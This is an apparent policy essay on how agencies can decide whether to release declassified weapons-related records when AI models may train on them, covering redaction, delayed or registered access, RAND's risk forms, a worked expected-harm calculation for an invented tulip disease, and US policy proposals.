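Full release is the right choice for most documents. Anyone can check the original, nobody has to decide who deserves to see it, and the agency has no access system to run. The agency can't undo the release later, but this matters only if the document adds something dangerous to what is already public.

A summary that leaves out the methods can sometimes meet the public's need. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon published fact sheets about secret tests in the 1960s that had exposed American sailors to chemical and biological substances. Veterans could learn from them what they had been exposed to and when, without the fact sheets explaining how to repeat the tests. However, readers have to trust whoever writes the summary. Corpus filters are also often more likely to keep a summary, which is written in clear, modern prose, than a technical report, so a model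 may learn the summary better than the original. If the dangerous part is a general idea that a capable person could develop, leaving out the procedure doesn't help much.

Redaction keeps the rest of a document in its original wording and shows historians where something is missing, but it also shows other readers which passage the agency thought dangerous. If an official draws a black box over a passage in a PDF without deleting the text underneath, extraction software may still copy the words into a training corpus. Two agencies may also redact different parts of the same report, and a model or a reader with both versions can fill the gaps. An agency should delete the text, run ordinary extraction software on the finished file to confirm the text is gone, and check for other releases of the same record.

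Delaying a release works best when the delay is tied to an event that will make the information less dangerous, such as the arrival of a vaccine or a fix for a weakness in a screening system. Without such an event, waiting may make the release riskier, because the models eventually trained on the document will be more capable. Delay is also harmful during an outbreak, when other scientists need results within days.

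An archive can instead let people read a document in a reading room or through a registered account. Ordinary crawlers can't get in, the archive knows who has seen the document, and historians can still check the original. But a registered reader can post a copy, and registration may put off journalists or anyone who has reason to fear the government. American agencies can't use this option for records they must release under the Freedom of Information Act, because the act doesn't let them attach conditions.

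Exclusion signals and canary strings take little effort to add, and they suit a document that the agency would release anyway. But they work only if developers cooperate, and they don't stop a person from downloading the file and giving it to a chatbot.

If a document is already in a corpus, a private notice lets developers remove it before the next training run and add its subject to the safeguards on their chatbots. But the agency has to decide whom to trust with a list of its most worrying documents, and it may have no contact with some developers of open-weight models. A notice makes most sense after an accidental release, or when the law requires a release the agency would have preferred to avoid. If an agency is free to withhold a document and considers it dangerous enough to warn several companies about, it should probably not post it on the web.

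### RAND's decision procedure

Atanda and colleagues designed their procedure for research at RAND's biosecurity centre, where staff may discover something hazardous while studying how to prevent an attack. The procedure uses two forms with 26 questions in total. Researchers complete the first with their proposal, usually in under half an hour. They describe what harmful information the project might produce, who could misuse it and how they would reduce the risk. They also describe the benefits, including any unrelated to the danger.

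The second form takes about an hour, and researchers fill it in once the project is under way. They answer several questions about likelihood and consequences on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages determine the project's place on a five-by-five grid. The researchers fill in both forms again before publication, in case the project has produced something unexpected. Managers make the final decision and can ask a panel of independent experts for advice.

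| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets |
| High | Share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

In the paper's example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences. This puts it in the intermediate group, so the researchers would publish their results but leave out the methods and sensitive data.

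The procedure needs some changes before an archive can use it. A declassification reviewer deals with research finished decades ago, so the last recommendation can only mean keeping the record secret. To take AI into account, reviewers could answer the likelihood questions twice, first assuming that only specialists will find the document and then assuming that any chatbot can find and explain it. If the answers are the same, AI is not a reason to treat the document differently.

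The grid is least reliable for events that are very unlikely but very damaging, which include most of the outcomes that worry biosecurity experts. A 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can both get the lowest likelihood score, although the second is a hundred times the first. Atanda and colleagues advise judging such cases especially carefully, and suggest that reviewers may need to estimate the expected harm directly.

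### A worked release decision

Suppose an agriculture ministry holds a 90-page report from 1963 about lantern blight, a tulip disease invented for this example. The ministry once ran a secret programme to ruin a rival country's bulb trade. Seventy pages record who ordered the programme and show that staff tested the blight on local farms without telling the farmers. The other 20 pages explain the method. A historian has asked to see the report.

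On the first form, the reviewers note that someone with a grudge against growers could misuse the method, but also that farming families could finally learn why their crops failed and plant scientists might learn to recognise an attack. On the second form, they rate misuse as very unlikely but potentially ruinous for the bulb industry, which places the report in the part of the grid where a direct estimate is most useful.

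The 70 pages of history explain a great deal and would help an attacker very little, so the ministry can publish them. The decision about the method is harder. A simple estimate of the harm that publishing it would add is:

added harm = (1 − *w*) × *p* × *L*

Here *w* is the chance that the method is already widely available, *p* is the added chance of misuse if it isn't, and *L* is the loss that misuse would cause. The formula assumes that one more copy of a widely available method adds no harm.

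The figures in this example are invented. The reviewers estimate the loss from misuse at $200 million. They value open publication of the method at $30,000, mostly for its use to historians and plant scientists. Registered access would provide $24,000 of that benefit and cost $5,000 to run, and they estimate that it would add a 1 in 20,000 chance of misuse. The table shows the benefit minus the costs and added harm, with withholding the method entirely counted as zero.

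| Chance that the method is already widely available | Added chance of misuse after open release | Net value of open release | Net value of registered access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10,000 (ignoring AI) | $14,000 | $11,000 |
| 20% | 3 in 10,000 (including AI) | −$18,000 | $11,000 |
| 60% | 3 in 10,000 (including AI) | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| 90% | 3 in 10,000 (including AI) | $24,000 | $18,000 |

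Open release comes out slightly ahead if the reviewers ignore AI, but registered access is the better choice if they include it. They don't need a precise estimate of AI's effect, because at a 20% chance of wide availability, any effect above about 1.2 in 10,000 leads to the same decision.

With AI included, open release becomes the better choice again once the chance that the method is already widely available passes 78%. The benefit of publishing it would have to be almost six times as large to have the same effect. The reviewers should therefore spend most of their time finding out who already has the method.

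Reviewers could search library catalogues, lists of archived web addresses and indexed corpora for copies and close paraphrases of the material. They should search for sensitive phrases on their own computers, because typing them into a public chatbot or search engine would reveal them to the company that runs it. They should distinguish between a method that is widely available and one that just isn't secret. If the only copy is in a foreign library, a determined person could get the method, but publishing it online would make that much easier.

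A large enough potential loss can outweigh every other factor. If the report concerned a human disease that could cause $1 trillion in damage, and the other figures stayed the same, open release would add $30 million of expected harm even with a 90% chance that the method was already widely available. Registered access would add $5 million. The ministry should then keep the method secret unless releasing it had a similarly large benefit, such as helping to make a vaccine during an outbreak.

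For lantern blight, with a 20% chance that the method is already public, the ministry would put the 70 pages online and the method in a reading room. It would first check that the history doesn't reveal the method's central idea. It would also say publicly that 20 pages are missing and why, and set a date to reconsider the decision.

Any dollar value for the truth about a secret programme is bound to be artificial, and two honest reviewers could disagree about every figure. The calculation still helps them see which disagreements affect the decision.

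### The Homeland Security and Belfer proposals

The US Department of Homeland Security proposed something close to a review for AI training in a 2024 report on AI and weapons threats, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the department called for criteria for the "tactical exclusion and/or protection" of sensitive chemical and biological data, such as genetic sequence information linked to a pathogen's ability to cause disease, from public databases on which AI could train. It also asked federal agencies to agree on classification guidance for areas where AI and weapons overlap.

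That request is more relevant to old documents. Currently, two agencies can reach different decisions about the same material, and a corpus builder needs only the more open version. The proposal on databases is aimed at collections of scientific data, and the word "tactical" implies removing selected items. The department would still have had to decide which items to remove, which is the hardest part.

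The recommendations were not binding. A spokesperson said the weapons of mass destruction office behind the report would explore how to carry them out through existing government groups, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The office no longer exists, and Congress has spread its staff and duties across the department, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026).

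In August 2026 the Belfer Center made a broader proposal, having found no government-wide framework for judging the dual-use risks of biological training data. It wants Congress to create a central office to set common standards for biological datasets, store them and manage access. Agencies would use the same risk levels, and accredited researchers would get faster access to the riskier data. Companies that develop the most advanced AI models would have to disclose the categories of biological datasets they trained on.

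A central office could help with the compilation effect, because its staff would know what several agencies had released. But the proposal is mainly about datasets, and the office could help someone reviewing a weapons report only if it were explicitly required to advise on documents too. The disclosure rule would also be of limited use to that reviewer, because a category such as "biomedical literature" doesn't show whether a company trained on a particular report.

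Little of this has become law. When the Belfer Center published its report, Congress had not passed any safety requirements for AI models or their biological risks. Members of both chambers had introduced bills in June 2026 to make biological data a strategic national resource. The White House's proposed framework for AI legislation, published in March 2026, contained no safeguards against biological risks. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reports that growing fears about AI are leading the administration to revive biosecurity work it had cut. None of these measures directs officials to consider whether a model might train on a declassified report.

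### What secrecy costs

Secrecy about past weapons programmes protects the people who ran them as well as the public. Records are often the only way for people exposed in old tests to find out what happened, and for historians to establish who gave the orders. Other countries also have an interest in these records. The Belfer Center notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, has no inspectors and no system for verifying compliance. Published records give outsiders some evidence to check, though they can't replace inspections.

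In June 2026, the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, published papers on more than 120 American-supported biological laboratories in over 30 countries. Russian propaganda had long claimed that such laboratories in Ukraine were secretly developing weapons. Williams (2026), in *What's really in the papers on Ukrainian "secret biolaboratories" declassified by the US?*, found no evidence for that claim in the papers and pointed out that the laboratories had never been secret. Social media accounts revived the claim anyway, but publishing the papers let reporters compare it with the documents.

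Science also slows down when reviewers remove methods, because other laboratories can't repeat the work or find its mistakes, and people developing vaccines or detection tests may have to rediscover what the original team knew. Filling in RAND's forms takes less than two hours, so most of the delay would come from waiting for a decision. Atanda and colleagues say that slow and opaque official reviews are one reason so little research goes through them.

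Officials already have strong incentives to withhold too much, since the public is more likely to blame them for a harmful release than for a useful document it never sees. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, says reviewers reflexively withhold whole categories of information, including the locations of historic nuclear weapons sites. In one absurd case, a watchdog group asked the CIA to review for declassification a 12,000-page weapons declaration that Iraq had given the United Nations Security Council in December 2002. The agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any such record, according to FAS.

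A model might train on almost anything that an agency puts online, so if that possibility were enough to justify secrecy, an official could use it to withhold any document. Rechecking old releases would also take a lot of time. When Congress ordered a search for nuclear information in 1999, declassification slowed considerably. A similar search for biological information that might interest an AI developer could take reviewers away from new requests for years, and many of the records it found would already have been copied.

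An agency could limit these drawbacks by requiring reviewers to explain what a model would add for a particular document beyond what a search engine and a library already provide. Each decision to withhold could expire after a few years unless someone renewed it. Atanda and colleagues also suggest publishing overall statistics and anonymised summaries of cases. Historians would have little to complain about if an archive reported withholding 20 pages out of 10,000 because of AI, but good reason to appeal if it reported withholding 4,000.
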